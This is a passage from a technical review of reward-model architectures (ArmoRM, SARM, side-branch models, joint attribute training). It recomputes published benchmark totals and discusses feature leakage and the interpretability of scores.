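SARM has a features-only design by the definition used for ArmoRM, because its score depends only on z. It discards much less information than a design with 19 ratings, though, because 192 active features out of 65,536 can describe a response in far more detail. TopK also makes the features a non-linear function of h, so SARM can compute scores that a linear head on h can't. As in any features-only design, an error that the middle layer doesn't represent can't lower the score.

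Learning preferences in the second stage can make the features less stable. The encoder is frozen, but the layers below it keep changing, so its inputs may no longer resemble the vectors it was trained on. A feature that responded to one kind of text could start responding to another. Koh and colleagues found a similar problem in jointly trained concept bottlenecks and could limit it by giving the concept labels more weight. SARM has no concept labels, and its second stage also drops the reconstruction loss, so the training objective has no term that keeps the features stable.

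*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this matters. The researchers applied autoencoders trained on an ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama model to six reward models built from the same family. The autoencoders rebuilt the vectors well in layers 0 to 9, but in later layers the error rose by orders of magnitude, which the researchers attribute to reward-model training. SARM takes its vectors from about layer 16 in a model of that size. The comparison is indirect, because SARM uses a different autoencoder and its lower layers may have changed less. To be safe, a developer could freeze those layers as well, or attach the encoder lower down, but either choice would leave the reward model less able to learn from preferences.

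### Naming features and changing their weights

The features start out unnamed. After training, the SARM team runs the reward model on a separate set of responses and records the sentences that activate each feature. GPT-4o then reads these sentences, describes what they have in common, and rates their consistency from 1 to 5. Because the features are named after training, the names at least describe how they behave in the finished reward model. Many features never get a name because they rarely activate.

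One of the features the team prints, number 17289, responds to harmful advice, such as offers to steal credit card details, and has a weight of −0.000877. Another, number 60427, which GPT-4o linked to ethical considerations, has a weight of +0.000706. Of the three sentences printed for number 60427, one is about respect and equality, and another warns against asking for sensitive information by email. The third is a polite invitation to ask more questions, which fits the label less well.

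To change the model's preferences, a developer multiplies a feature's weight by a constant m. The score of a response then changes by

(m − 1)·wᵢ·zᵢ

which is zero whenever feature i is inactive. The team did this with a safety feature, and the scores of safe responses to safety prompts rose while the others barely moved. A change to one of ArmoRM's attribute weights is much less selective, because every response has a rating for every attribute.

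The team still needed labels to find its safety feature, which it picked by comparing how often each feature activated on chosen and rejected responses to safety prompts. One concept can also be spread over several features. Besides feature 17289, the team lists separate features for violence and crime, for instructions to commit illegal acts, and for taking risks and facing the consequences. A developer who wanted to change how the model scores criminal advice would probably have to adjust all four.

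The main trade-off is that attributes chosen in advance are always scored, while features found without labels can capture patterns nobody thought to list. ArmoRM always gives a correctness rating because its developers trained a head to predict one, though the prediction may be poor. SARM needs no ratings and can pick up, for example, a habit of ending with an offer of more help. But it may have no feature for correctness, and its developers acknowledge that some features have unclear meanings. Attribute heads therefore suit a developer who already knows which qualities matter and has the ratings to train on, while sparse features are more useful for discovering what a reward model has learned to reward.

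*SparseRM* describes a compromise in which preference labels select the features. It uses a publicly available autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged, so the features keep their meaning. The method compares how often each feature is active on chosen and on rejected responses, then keeps the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. A small network with about 132,000 weights turns these 256 features into a score. The team could train on as few as 1,000 preference pairs for a single task such as safety.

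Each of the 256 numbers measures how far h extends along the direction of a selected feature, rather than the feature's strength. In the two-number example above, h = (3, 4) has only one active feature, but it extends 3 and 4 units along the directions of the two inactive ones. The scorer would receive all three numbers. An inactive feature can therefore still raise or lower the score, which makes the result harder to explain than a SARM score, where inactive features contribute nothing.

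## Whether structure raises accuracy once data and compute are counted

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of test cases in which it scores the better response highest. Models with auxiliary features have often beaten single scalar heads on this measure, but the models that did so usually also had more training data, more parameters or more computation per response, any of which can raise accuracy on its own.

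The main comparisons use five benchmarks:

- RewardBench, from 2024, has pairs of responses in four main categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code).
- RewardBench 2, its harder successor from 2025, mostly asks the model to pick the one good response out of four.
- RM-Bench pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and varies their style, so that in its Hard setting the wrong response is the more polished one.
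- JudgeBench has pairs of responses to difficult questions, where one response is objectively correct and the other isn't.
- IFBench, which Peng and colleagues built, has 444 pairs in which the chosen response obeys every constraint in the prompt and the rejected one breaks at least one.

Random guessing would get 50% on any test made of pairs. Several of the scores below are lower than that.

### Totals from two different formulas

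The Structural Reward Model adds text from five side branches to the scorer's input. Liu and colleagues tested it on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, and they define the overall score as the average of the three benchmark scores. The last column below is calculated from this definition for every row, and the IFBench column averages that benchmark's three difficulty levels.

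| Reward model | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBench | IFBench | Overall, printed | Overall, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 77.5 | 25.1 | 59.1 | 67.2 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 78.0 | 31.8 | 57.8 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 82.7 | 35.1 | 55.8 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 27.9 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
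| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 60.5 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9.3 | 20.2 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B with branches | 75.4 | 39.5 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | 72.6 | 19.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| InternLM2 7B with branches | 78.4 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 74.4 | 26.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| InternLM2 20B with branches | 79.1 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

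The totals in the three rows with branches match the stated formula, but those in the other nine do not. Those nine rows, including the totals, are identical to rows in a table that Peng and colleagues published seven months earlier. Reusing published baselines is normal, but these totals come from a different formula. They fit an average of four numbers that counts RM-Bench's two settings separately and weights every IFBench pair equally.

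As a result, the printed gains compare totals on different scales and overstate the branches' advantage. With the formula that Liu and colleagues state, the gain falls from 11.1 points to about 7.7 for the 7B model and from 7.9 to 4.6 for the 20B model. Using the older formula for every row would give gains of 10.2 and 7.0.

The correction also changes the ranking. In the printed scores, the Llama model with branches beats every model without branches. With the recomputed scores, it trails the 27B Skywork model and GPT-4o and is 0.2 points ahead of the 8B Skywork model, which has a single head and is about the same size as the scorer alone.

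Peng and colleagues also tested systems that are not in the newer table. By the same recomputation, OpenAI's o3-mini scores 66.1, DeepSeek-R1 scores 70.5, and the best version of their own system, which adds checks to ArmoRM's score, scores 72.2. All three score higher than the best model with side branches.

### A baseline that wasn't a reward model

The most striking result in the table is the rise from 11.3 to 60.8 for Llama 3 8B. The lower score is from an ordinary chat model, not trained as a reward model, that Peng and colleagues prompted to act as a judge.

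The model presumably scored 2.6% on JudgeBench because it mostly failed to give a verdict that the test software could use. Poor judgement alone can't explain a result that low, because a developer could get a very accurate judge by reversing the verdicts of one that was wrong 97% of the time. Training the model to output a score would solve the problem of unusable verdicts with or without side branches.

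A fair baseline would be the same Llama model with a scalar head, trained on the same preference pairs without the added texts, but the table doesn't include one. The 8B Skywork model is the nearest substitute and scores almost the same, although its developers used different data and a slightly newer Llama model.

The InternLM2 rows are more informative because their baselines are real reward models. But those baselines are released models with their own training data, and Liu and colleagues don't describe the preference pairs they used for the benchmark versions with branches. Five 8-billion-parameter branches and a 7-billion-parameter scorer also add up to 47 billion parameters, although the branches could share most of their weights because they were fine-tuned with small add-ons.

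### Where the gain comes from

Most of the improvement comes from RM-Bench, especially its Hard setting, where the 7B model rises from 19.9% to 46.8% and the 20B model from 26.1% to 47.4%. RM-Bench accounts for 5.5 of the 7B model's 7.7-point overall gain and 4.3 of the 20B model's 4.6-point gain.

With a score of 19.9% on the Hard setting, the model picks the wrong response about four times out of five, so it errs almost systematically in favor of good style. The branches remove much of that bias, but the model is still unreliable, because even the best version scores below 50%.

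With a fact-checking branch, the 7B model gains only 2.5 points on JudgeBench and the 20B model loses 1.9, even though the benchmark's knowledge questions have objectively correct answers and should therefore suit fact-checking. The questions may be too hard for the branch. An 8B fact-checker may hold less factual knowledge than the 20B scorer that uses its output, and its mistakes could then make the scorer less accurate.

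The changes on IFBench are small, and the benchmark has few pairs. Its easiest level has only 47, so each pair is worth 2.1 points of that level's score, but the stated formula gives that level the same weight as the hardest one, which has 264. The 7B model with branches is listed at 75.1% on the easiest level, which a single run could not produce because the nearest possible scores are 74.5% and 76.6%. An average over several runs could give 75.1%, although Liu and colleagues don't mention averaging.

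### Removing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one branch at a time to see how much accuracy fell. Removing the fact-checking branch lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on RM-Bench, 14.6 on JudgeBench and 12.3 on IFBench. Removing the semantic branch lowered it by 9.6, 7.5 and 7.8 points on the same benchmarks, and removing any other branch lowered it by between 1.3 and 5.1 points.

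These losses are hard to reconcile with the main results. With all five branches, the 20B model gets 59.8% on JudgeBench. Subtracting 14.6 points leaves 45.2%, below the 61.7% it gets with no branches. The 7B model would fall to 44.1%, compared with 56.2% without branches. Even if the losses are percentages of the original score, both models would do worse with four branches than with none.

This could happen if the team deleted the fact-check from the input without retraining the scorer. A scorer trained with fact-checks may do badly without them, so the ablation would measure how much the scorer depends on the branch rather than how much the branch improves accuracy. To measure the improvement, the team would have to train a new scorer with only the other four branches.

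In a more useful ablation, Peng and colleagues replaced each of their system's two checks, on facts and on constraints, with a single step in which the same language model scores the response. The first row below is calculated from their main table, and all IFBench pairs have equal weight here.

| System | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 55.7 | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM plus direct scores from GPT-4o mini | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
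| ArmoRM plus checks run by GPT-4o mini | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| ArmoRM plus direct scores from Llama 3 8B | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| ArmoRM plus checks run with Llama 3 8B | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| The same, with the right check always chosen | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, the checks add 9 to 18 points over direct scores from the same model. Neither version needs new preference data, and both use the same ArmoRM score, so extra training data can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that breaking a judgement into specific checks can raise accuracy.

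The gains also appear where they would be expected from the method's design. Replacing only the fact-check lowers RM-Bench from 73.1% to 54.0% but IFBench by just 1.9 points. Replacing only the constraint check lowers IFBench from 75.5% to 60.4% and slightly raises RM-Bench. The drop in IFBench is not surprising, because counting words with a program is more reliable than asking a language model whether a response is under 100 words.

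The comparison still doesn't equalise computation, because a fact-check takes several steps and a direct score takes one. A judge given the same computation to reason before scoring might close some of the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, gets 74.4% on JudgeBench with no separate checks, compared with 68.2% for the system with GPT-4o mini. But R1 is a different and much larger model, so its higher score may not come from the extra reasoning.

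In the Llama rows, the full system does worse on JudgeBench than direct scoring, 52.9% against 55.5%. Accuracy rose to 73.1% when the researchers bypassed the router, the component that selects which checks to run, and always ran the fact-check. The router was therefore failing to select the right check, an error that a single scalar head can't make because it has no router.

Some of the differences may be noise. When Peng and colleagues let the GPT-4o mini system use Google, its accuracy on IFBench's easiest level fell from 78.7% to 68.1%, while accuracy on the middle level rose from 69.2% to 80.5%. A search engine shouldn't much affect whether a response meets a length limit. Since scores on these small subsets can swing by around 10 points, a gain of two or three points is weak evidence of improvement.

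### Results from trained policies

Liu and colleagues' company test has a better baseline than their public benchmarks. They trained the same policy, InternLM2-20B, with either an ordinary reward model or one with branches, but they don't say which backbone either reward model used. The training set had 1.8 million labelled preference samples, and the test set had about 150,000 separate samples. They compared policies trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs, and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Each cell gives the result in percent, first with the ordinary reward model and then with branches.

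| Measure | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1 → 81.6 | 81.7 → 84.0 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Factual knowledge | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 80.6 → 82.4 |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 14.5 → 8.6 | 15.1 → 8.8 | 13.7 → 8.2 |
| Creativity | 75.2 → 79.5 | 77.8 → 81.7 | 78.5 → 82.8 |
| Complex reasoning | 61.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 68.9 | 62.9 → 68.4 |

Every measure improves with every training method. Hallucination falls the most in relative terms, by about 40% in each case, which is consistent with the fact-checking branch penalising false claims. With 150,000 test samples, sampling error would shift an accuracy figure by only about 0.1 points. A second training run could easily shift it by more, and the table gives no figures for repeated runs.

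The hallucination rate falls by around six points, while factual knowledge rises by 1.5 to 3.1. A policy can reduce hallucination without learning new facts, for example by making fewer claims or hedging more. The higher creativity and reasoning scores suggest that the policies didn't just become more cautious, but Liu and colleagues don't explain how they graded any of these measures. If a model similar to the fact-checking branch graded hallucination, it would tend to give favorable scores to a policy trained to score well on that branch.

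Compute was also unequal in the company test. The model with branches had five additional language models and their judge-approved training texts, and those resources could have gone into a larger ordinary reward model. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private. It is still stronger evidence than the benchmark table, since at least the starting policy was the same.

Peng and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with public data. They used ArmoRM, with and without their Llama-based checks, to pick the best and worst of eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on each set of pairs with DPO. Before training, the policy answered 54.8% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Training on the pairs picked by ArmoRM alone lowered this to 51.6%, while training on the pairs picked with the checks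 raised it to 55.3%. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the two policies scored almost the same, 6.0 and 6.1 out of 10. The checks seem to have improved the qualities they measured but had little effect on general quality.

### When attributes arrive with more data

The main historical result for attribute heads is from 2024. ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues' gated model, scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. The backbone was frozen, so the two models compute the same vector for each response and differ only in the layers after it.

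This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, because ArmoRM's attribute heads and gate also learned from far more data. The attribute heads used about 585,000 rated examples, and the gate used about one million preference pairs. Training a scalar head on those pairs, with the backbone still frozen, would show how much of the 5.4-point gain came from the attributes. A small neural network would be a fairer comparison than a linear head, because ArmoRM's gate is non-linear. Head shape alone can matter, as it did in the BaseReward study.

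The gain was also uneven. Scores rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on harder chat and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning, but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 on ordinary chat. The added data included 80,000 pairs about the steps of mathematical solutions and 50,000 about code, which probably helped raise the reasoning score. Another eight-billion-parameter model in the table, which predicts preferences without attribute scores, reached 94.7 on reasoning, so a model of this size could come close to 97.3 without named attributes.

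ArmoRM has since lost its lead. On RewardBench 2, it scores 66.5, while the 8B Skywork model, which has a single scalar head, scores 71.8. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues used ratings from ArmoRM, an attribute model, to select much of Skywork's training data. Their result shows that well-chosen training pairs can matter more for accuracy than an elaborate output layer, but not that the same pairs would have been available without ArmoRM.

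### Joint training and what it should beat

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a scalar head improves when it is trained on a shared backbone with a second head that learns from attribute ratings. Their larger setup used 400,000 preference pairs and 240,000 responses rated by GPT-4. The smaller one used 40,000 pairs and 20,000 responses rated by people. The table gives average scores over RewardBench's four main categories.

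| Base model and data | Attributes alone | Single head alone | Joint model, scalar head | Joint model, attribute head | Best rival without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 50.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 55.8 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 66.0 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 76.4 |

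On Gemma with the larger datasets, a model trained only on attributes does little better than guessing, but adding attributes to a scalar model raises its score by 4.6 points. Adding attributes improves the scalar head throughout the table, by between 3.5 and 9.3 points.

The models in these comparisons differ in more than architecture. The joint model has more data because it learns from the rated responses as well as the pairs. The single-head results also come from an earlier paper by other researchers, who may have used different training settings.

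The last column suggests another reason for caution, because the best rival in every row is a version of GRM, a scalar reward model that must also keep generating text well during training. GRM uses no attribute ratings but recovers most of the gain, and the joint model's scalar head scores only 0.3 to 1.5 points higher. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the backbone a second task, which makes it harder for preference training to distort what the backbone has already learned. Predicting ratings would be one of several good tasks for this purpose.

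An experiment in the appendix comes closer to holding the text constant. Zhang and colleagues converted UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs and trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model either on the pairs alone or on the pairs and ratings together. Adding the ratings raised the scalar head's score from 52.9 to 56.4. This is better evidence that ratings contain useful information that pairs leave out. But both scores are close to chance, and adding ratings may help a stronger model less.

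Zhang and colleagues also claim that their method lets a 7B model beat a 70B one, by 89.0 to 88.8 on RewardBench. The benchmark has roughly 3,000 pairs, so a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The smaller model wins clearly only on ordinary chat, by 3.7 points, and loses on safety and reasoning. It also trained on 40,000 preference pairs beyond the 20,000 rated responses that both models used. The two models did about equally well overall, which is still impressive given the difference in size.

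For this comparison, the researchers replaced the plain average of attribute scores with a trained gate like ArmoRM's. The same base model and datasets gave 79.9 with the plain average, so the gate seems to account for about nine points. That effect is surprisingly large for a gate trained on pairs the backbone had already learned from, so it is worth testing separately. It would also be useful to test how much an equally flexible layer could add to the scalar head.

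An 8B version matches ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4 with one-sixteenth as much training data. (ArmoRM's earlier score of 89.0 is also from RewardBench, but it includes older datasets at half weight.) The saving in data is smaller than it appears, because the 8B version was trained on the Skywork preference pairs that ArmoRM had helped select. It therefore benefited indirectly from some of ArmoRM's larger training set.

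### The same pairs with sparse features

The two models with the most similar preference data are SARM, the sparse-autoencoder model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and the 8B Skywork model, both trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs. On RewardBench 2, SARM scores 73.6 and Skywork 71.8, even though SARM keeps only the lower half of its backbone and has 4.3 billion parameters to Skywork's 7.5 billion.

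| Category | Skywork-Reward 8B | SARM 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| Safety | 94.2 | 91.3 |
| Focus | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Ties | 71.7 | 79.6 |

Most of the advantage comes from Ties, a category of questions with several acceptable answers. A good model should score all the acceptable answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one acceptable answer over another. Sparse features might help, since two equally good answers could activate mostly the same features and get similar scores. SARM leads by an average of 0.7 points over the other five categories, but it is worse on factuality and safety.

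The two teams used the same preference data but different training settings, and SARM's autoencoder had also learned from web text. The other reward models of about Skywork's size in the benchmark table score between 66.5 and 70.7, so a lead of 1.8 points could come from a better training recipe.

The SARM team tested whether the extra layer helps only because it is large. When they replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. An autoencoder pretrained on every token, instead of on the last token of each sentence, scored 71.5. The pretraining therefore matters as well as the layer's size.

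But neither test measures how well the shortened backbone would do with an ordinary scalar head. The middle layers of a language model may simply be well suited to predicting preferences, since the last layers specialise in choosing the next word. If an ordinary head on the middle layer also scored about 73, the sparse features would not have raised accuracy. They would still help with interpretability, because a developer would get readable features without losing accuracy.

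The smaller SARM models, built from a 3B backbone, score 62.5 and 64.2, but the table has no scalar model of that size to compare them with. The version built from the 8B backbone scores nine points higher, a gap five times SARM's lead over Skywork, so the choice of backbone mattered far more than the difference between the two designs.

SARM has the highest score in its table, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a 27-billion-parameter model at 72.5. The table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, the single-head family that Liu, Zeng and colleagues also released in 2025. Comparing SARM with the older Skywork model is a good test of architecture because both used the same preference data, but it doesn't show which approach produces the most accurate reward model.

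### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments compares a single-head model with an auxiliary-feature model using the same data, number of parameters and computation per response. For attribute heads, the computation is already almost equal, so the main task is to match the data. A developer could convert the attribute ratings into preference pairs and add them to the scalar model's training set, then give both models output layers of similar size.

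Side branches need a much larger correction for compute. As a rough rule, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. Suppose the prompt and response have 500 tokens, and each of five 8B branches reads them and writes 100 more. The branches use about 48 trillion operations, and a 7B scorer that reads the original text and all the branch outputs, 1,000 tokens in total, uses another 14 trillion. Without branches, the 7B scorer uses only 7 trillion. With the combined 62 trillion operations, a developer could instead run a scalar model of about 62 billion parameters on the original 500 tokens.

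A useful comparison would be a scalar model of about 60 billion parameters trained on exactly the same pairs as the model with branches. The 70B model in the first table is roughly that size, and it scores 59.2, below the 7B model with branches at 63.1. But it also scores below the 8B Skywork model, so its low score clearly wasn't due to its size.

A further control would keep the extra text but not divide it into named parts. One general-purpose model could write 500 tokens of unrestricted analysis for the same scorer to read. If five specialised branches were still more accurate, the gain would come from the structure itself. If accuracy were equal, the gain would come from having a model write about the response before scoring it, and naming the branches would help only human readers.

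## Whether the named features explain the score

Suppose a reward model gives the 382 kg answer a low score and a correctness rating of 0.1. A developer can conclude that the score is low because the answer is wrong only if three things are true: the rating measures correctness, the score depends on the rating, and changing the rating changes the score in the way the rating's name suggests. The first two conditions are independent, since a rating could measure correctness perfectly without affecting the score, or determine the score while measuring something else.

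The structure of the model settles some of this before anyone runs an experiment:

| Design | Does the feature measure what its name says? | Does the score depend on it? | Does editing it change the score predictably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of ratings | Not guaranteed | Yes, unless its weight is zero | Yes, for the number itself |
| Weighted sum of sparse features | Not guaranteed | Yes, when the feature is active | Yes, for the number itself |
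| Written texts given to a scorer with the response | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Attribute heads used only in training | Not guaranteed | No | No effect |

No design guarantees that a feature's name accurately describes what it measures, but with a weighted sum, a developer can calculate how much each rating adds to the score. If correctness has a weight of 0.6, and the developer changes its rating from 0.1 to 0.9 while leaving the other ratings fixed, the score rises by 0.48. If a policy rewrites the response to give the right figure, the helpfulness and clarity ratings may change too, so the score could rise by more or less than 0.48.

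When the scorer takes a branch's text as input alongside the response, there is no explicit formula showing how that text contributes to the score, and a fact-check that has no effect on the score would still look like a good explanation of it.

### Leakage

A concept bottleneck leaks when a feature carries information that its name doesn't mention. Joint training encourages this, because the preference loss favours any change to a feature that helps predict which response people choose. Suppose annotators like correct answers and, among equally correct ones, longer answers. The model has a single feature, correctness, with a weight of 5:

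| Response | True correctness | Predicted correctness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If any prediction above 0.5 counts as "correct", the head labels every answer accurately. But the two correct answers' scores differ by one point, so the model gives the longer one a 73% chance of being preferred, and the breakdown attributes the whole gap to correctness.

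One way to measure leakage is to replace the predictions with the true values. Both correct answers then score 5, and the preference for length disappears. If the model also gets worse at predicting preferences, the head's output probably contained information about something besides correctness. Koh and colleagues got this result when they gave concept errors too little weight in joint training. The test isn't conclusive, because the final layer may have learned to compensate for the head's ordinary mistakes.

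A more direct measure, from information theory, is how much someone who already knows the true value can learn from the prediction. In the table, a tester who knows that an answer is correct can tell from a prediction of 0.9 or 0.7 whether it is long. If long and short answers are equally common, the prediction leaks one bit of information. Laguna and colleagues warn that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to leakage, and cite a 2025 workshop paper by Makonnen and others that uses information theory to measure it.

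Preference data contain a lot of information that the named features don't describe but that could leak into their scores. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained scalar reward models on many overlapping subsets of two human preference datasets, then looked for properties of a pair that predicted whether the models would rank it correctly. In one dataset, which had responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. A jointly trained head labelled "correctness" could therefore learn to recognise the style of a popular model.

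A developer who checks only a reward model's accuracy on preferences can't tell how accurate its concepts are. Laguna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which concept labels to collect, 320 at a time. Choosing the labels expected to be most informative improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, but accuracy on preferences was about the same either way, even though the team had computed the preference labels from the concept labels.

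### Ratings that follow a general impression

ArmoRM avoids one route to leakage because its heads are frozen before the gate learns from preferences. But a rating can still mix several qualities if the person or model that supplied it mixed them. For example, most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with verbosity until Wang and colleagues corrected for it.

The low factuality rating for "Robots" suggested a similar problem in the ratings that Go and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5. Three answers about the Mona Lisa show it more clearly, again with rescaled ratings, where 0 is average:

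| Response | Factuality | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Mona Lisa: right painter, right museum | 1.690 | 0.880 |
| Mona Lisa: wrong painter, wrong century | 0.278 | 0.239 |
| Mona Lisa: wrong painter, right century | −0.851 | −1.041 |

The spacing of the published factuality values implies that the original ratings were 10, 5 and 1 out of 10. The answer with both facts wrong therefore got a 5, which is above average, while the answer with only the painter wrong got the lowest possible rating. That answer is a single plain sentence, yet its readability score is one standard deviation below average. GPT-3.5 seems to have marked it down on everything. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that a model's "readability" score can have little to do with how easy a text is to read.

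Laguna and colleagues found no proper test of ArmoRM's individual heads. Such a test would use held-out responses that people have rated on HelpSteer's five attributes, and correlate every head's predictions with every set of ratings. The correctness head's predictions should correlate more strongly with the correctness ratings than the helpfulness head's do. If the two correlate equally well, the separate names add nothing. The test should also compare responses to the same prompt, since responses to easy prompts get good ratings on every attribute, which would inflate all the correlations.

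### Weights that change with the rater

Even if each rating were accurate, the weights might not describe what people value. Go and colleagues fitted their weighted sum twice to the same preference data, once with GPT-3.5 supplying the ratings and once with Flan-T5. These are all 14 weights, with the fault-finding questions renamed so that a higher rating is always better:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
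|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Lack of bias | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
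| Understands intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.27 over all 14 features, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Go and colleagues nevertheless describe the orders as generally consistent, except for a few features. Detail, factuality and specificity keep the same rank, but the feature for considering context has the largest weight with Flan-T5 and the tenth largest with GPT-3.5, and the weights of three features change sign.

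A developer who wanted to know whether annotators liked readable answers would get opposite results from the two models. Each weight describes the effect of one feature when all the others stay the same, so the negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that annotators disliked readability. "Readability" and "easy to understand" mean nearly the same thing, and an answer that is one standard deviation better on both gains 0.253 points with GPT-3.5 but only 0.004 with Flan-T5, where the two weights almost cancel. When features overlap this much, a regression can split the weight between them in many ways without losing accuracy.

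Another of the team's experiments suggests that the data fit more than one explanation. The researchers used Flan-T5 versions of the model to select the best of 16 responses, and had Claude 2 compare each selection with a random response from the same 16. The selected response won 70.7% of the time with helpfulness as the only feature, 75.4% with six features, and 74.2% with all 14. The standard errors are around three points, so a one-feature explanation and a 14-feature explanation perform about equally well. Rewording all the questions gave a win rate of 71.7%, which is also within the noise, but this comparison doesn't show whether the weights stayed the same.

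The weights accurately describe how each fitted model computes its score. A developer can use them to predict what the model will reward, but not to learn why people preferred one response to another.

### Reading a single linear head

A scalar head has no named features, but researchers can still inspect it. *reward-lens* argues that reward models are in some respects easier to analyse than ordinary language models. The output is one number instead of a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, and preference pairs supply ready-made contrasts. The head's weights, w, also fix the direction to examine. Each layer of the backbone adds two vectors to a running total, one from an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. If the final normalisation step is treated as fixed, the score is a sum of their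 contributions:

score = w·(starting vector) + sum over layers of (w·attention output + w·feed-forward output) + b

Applying w to the running total partway through the network shows how the preference builds up. Tests of the library used about 695 RewardBench pairs, with the 8B Skywork model as the single-head example and ArmoRM as the model with 19 attribute heads. The table gives the depth at which the gap between the two responses' scores first reached half its final size, where 0 is the bottom of the network and 1 is the top. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across pairs.

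| Type of pair | Depth in Skywork | Depth in ArmoRM | Average final gap in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, the preference forms at nearly the same depth for every type of pair, around the 29th of 32 layers. In ArmoRM, it forms earlier on average, and the depth varies far more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to ArmoRM's several objectives and its gate.

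That interpretation may be wrong. By default, the library examines ArmoRM along the plain average of its 19 attribute directions, which leaves out the gate, so the results may not describe the score ArmoRM outputs. The ArmoRM depths also have exactly the same order as the final gaps. When the final gap is very small, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can easily exceed half of it, which would make the preference seem to form early and at unpredictable depths.

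The library also ranks sublayers by their contribution to the score. For any two types of pair, Skywork's top-ten lists share nine or ten sublayers, while ArmoRM's share six to eight. ArmoRM may therefore use somewhat different parts of the network for different qualities, as a developer would hope.

A sublayer can make a large contribution to the score even if changing that sublayer has little effect. *reward-lens* measures this effect with activation patching, which replaces a sublayer's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and then recomputes the score. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last feed-forward sublayer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward sublayer changed the score by 30.31 points. Across all 64 sublayers, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged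 −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

Each model's average comes from only three pairs, so the exact values are unreliable. The disagreement is unsurprising, because everything later in the network depends on the first layers, while other paths can make up for a missing late layer. A developer can therefore have a completely accurate breakdown of a score and still misjudge which part to change. The same could happen with named attributes if several of them overlap.

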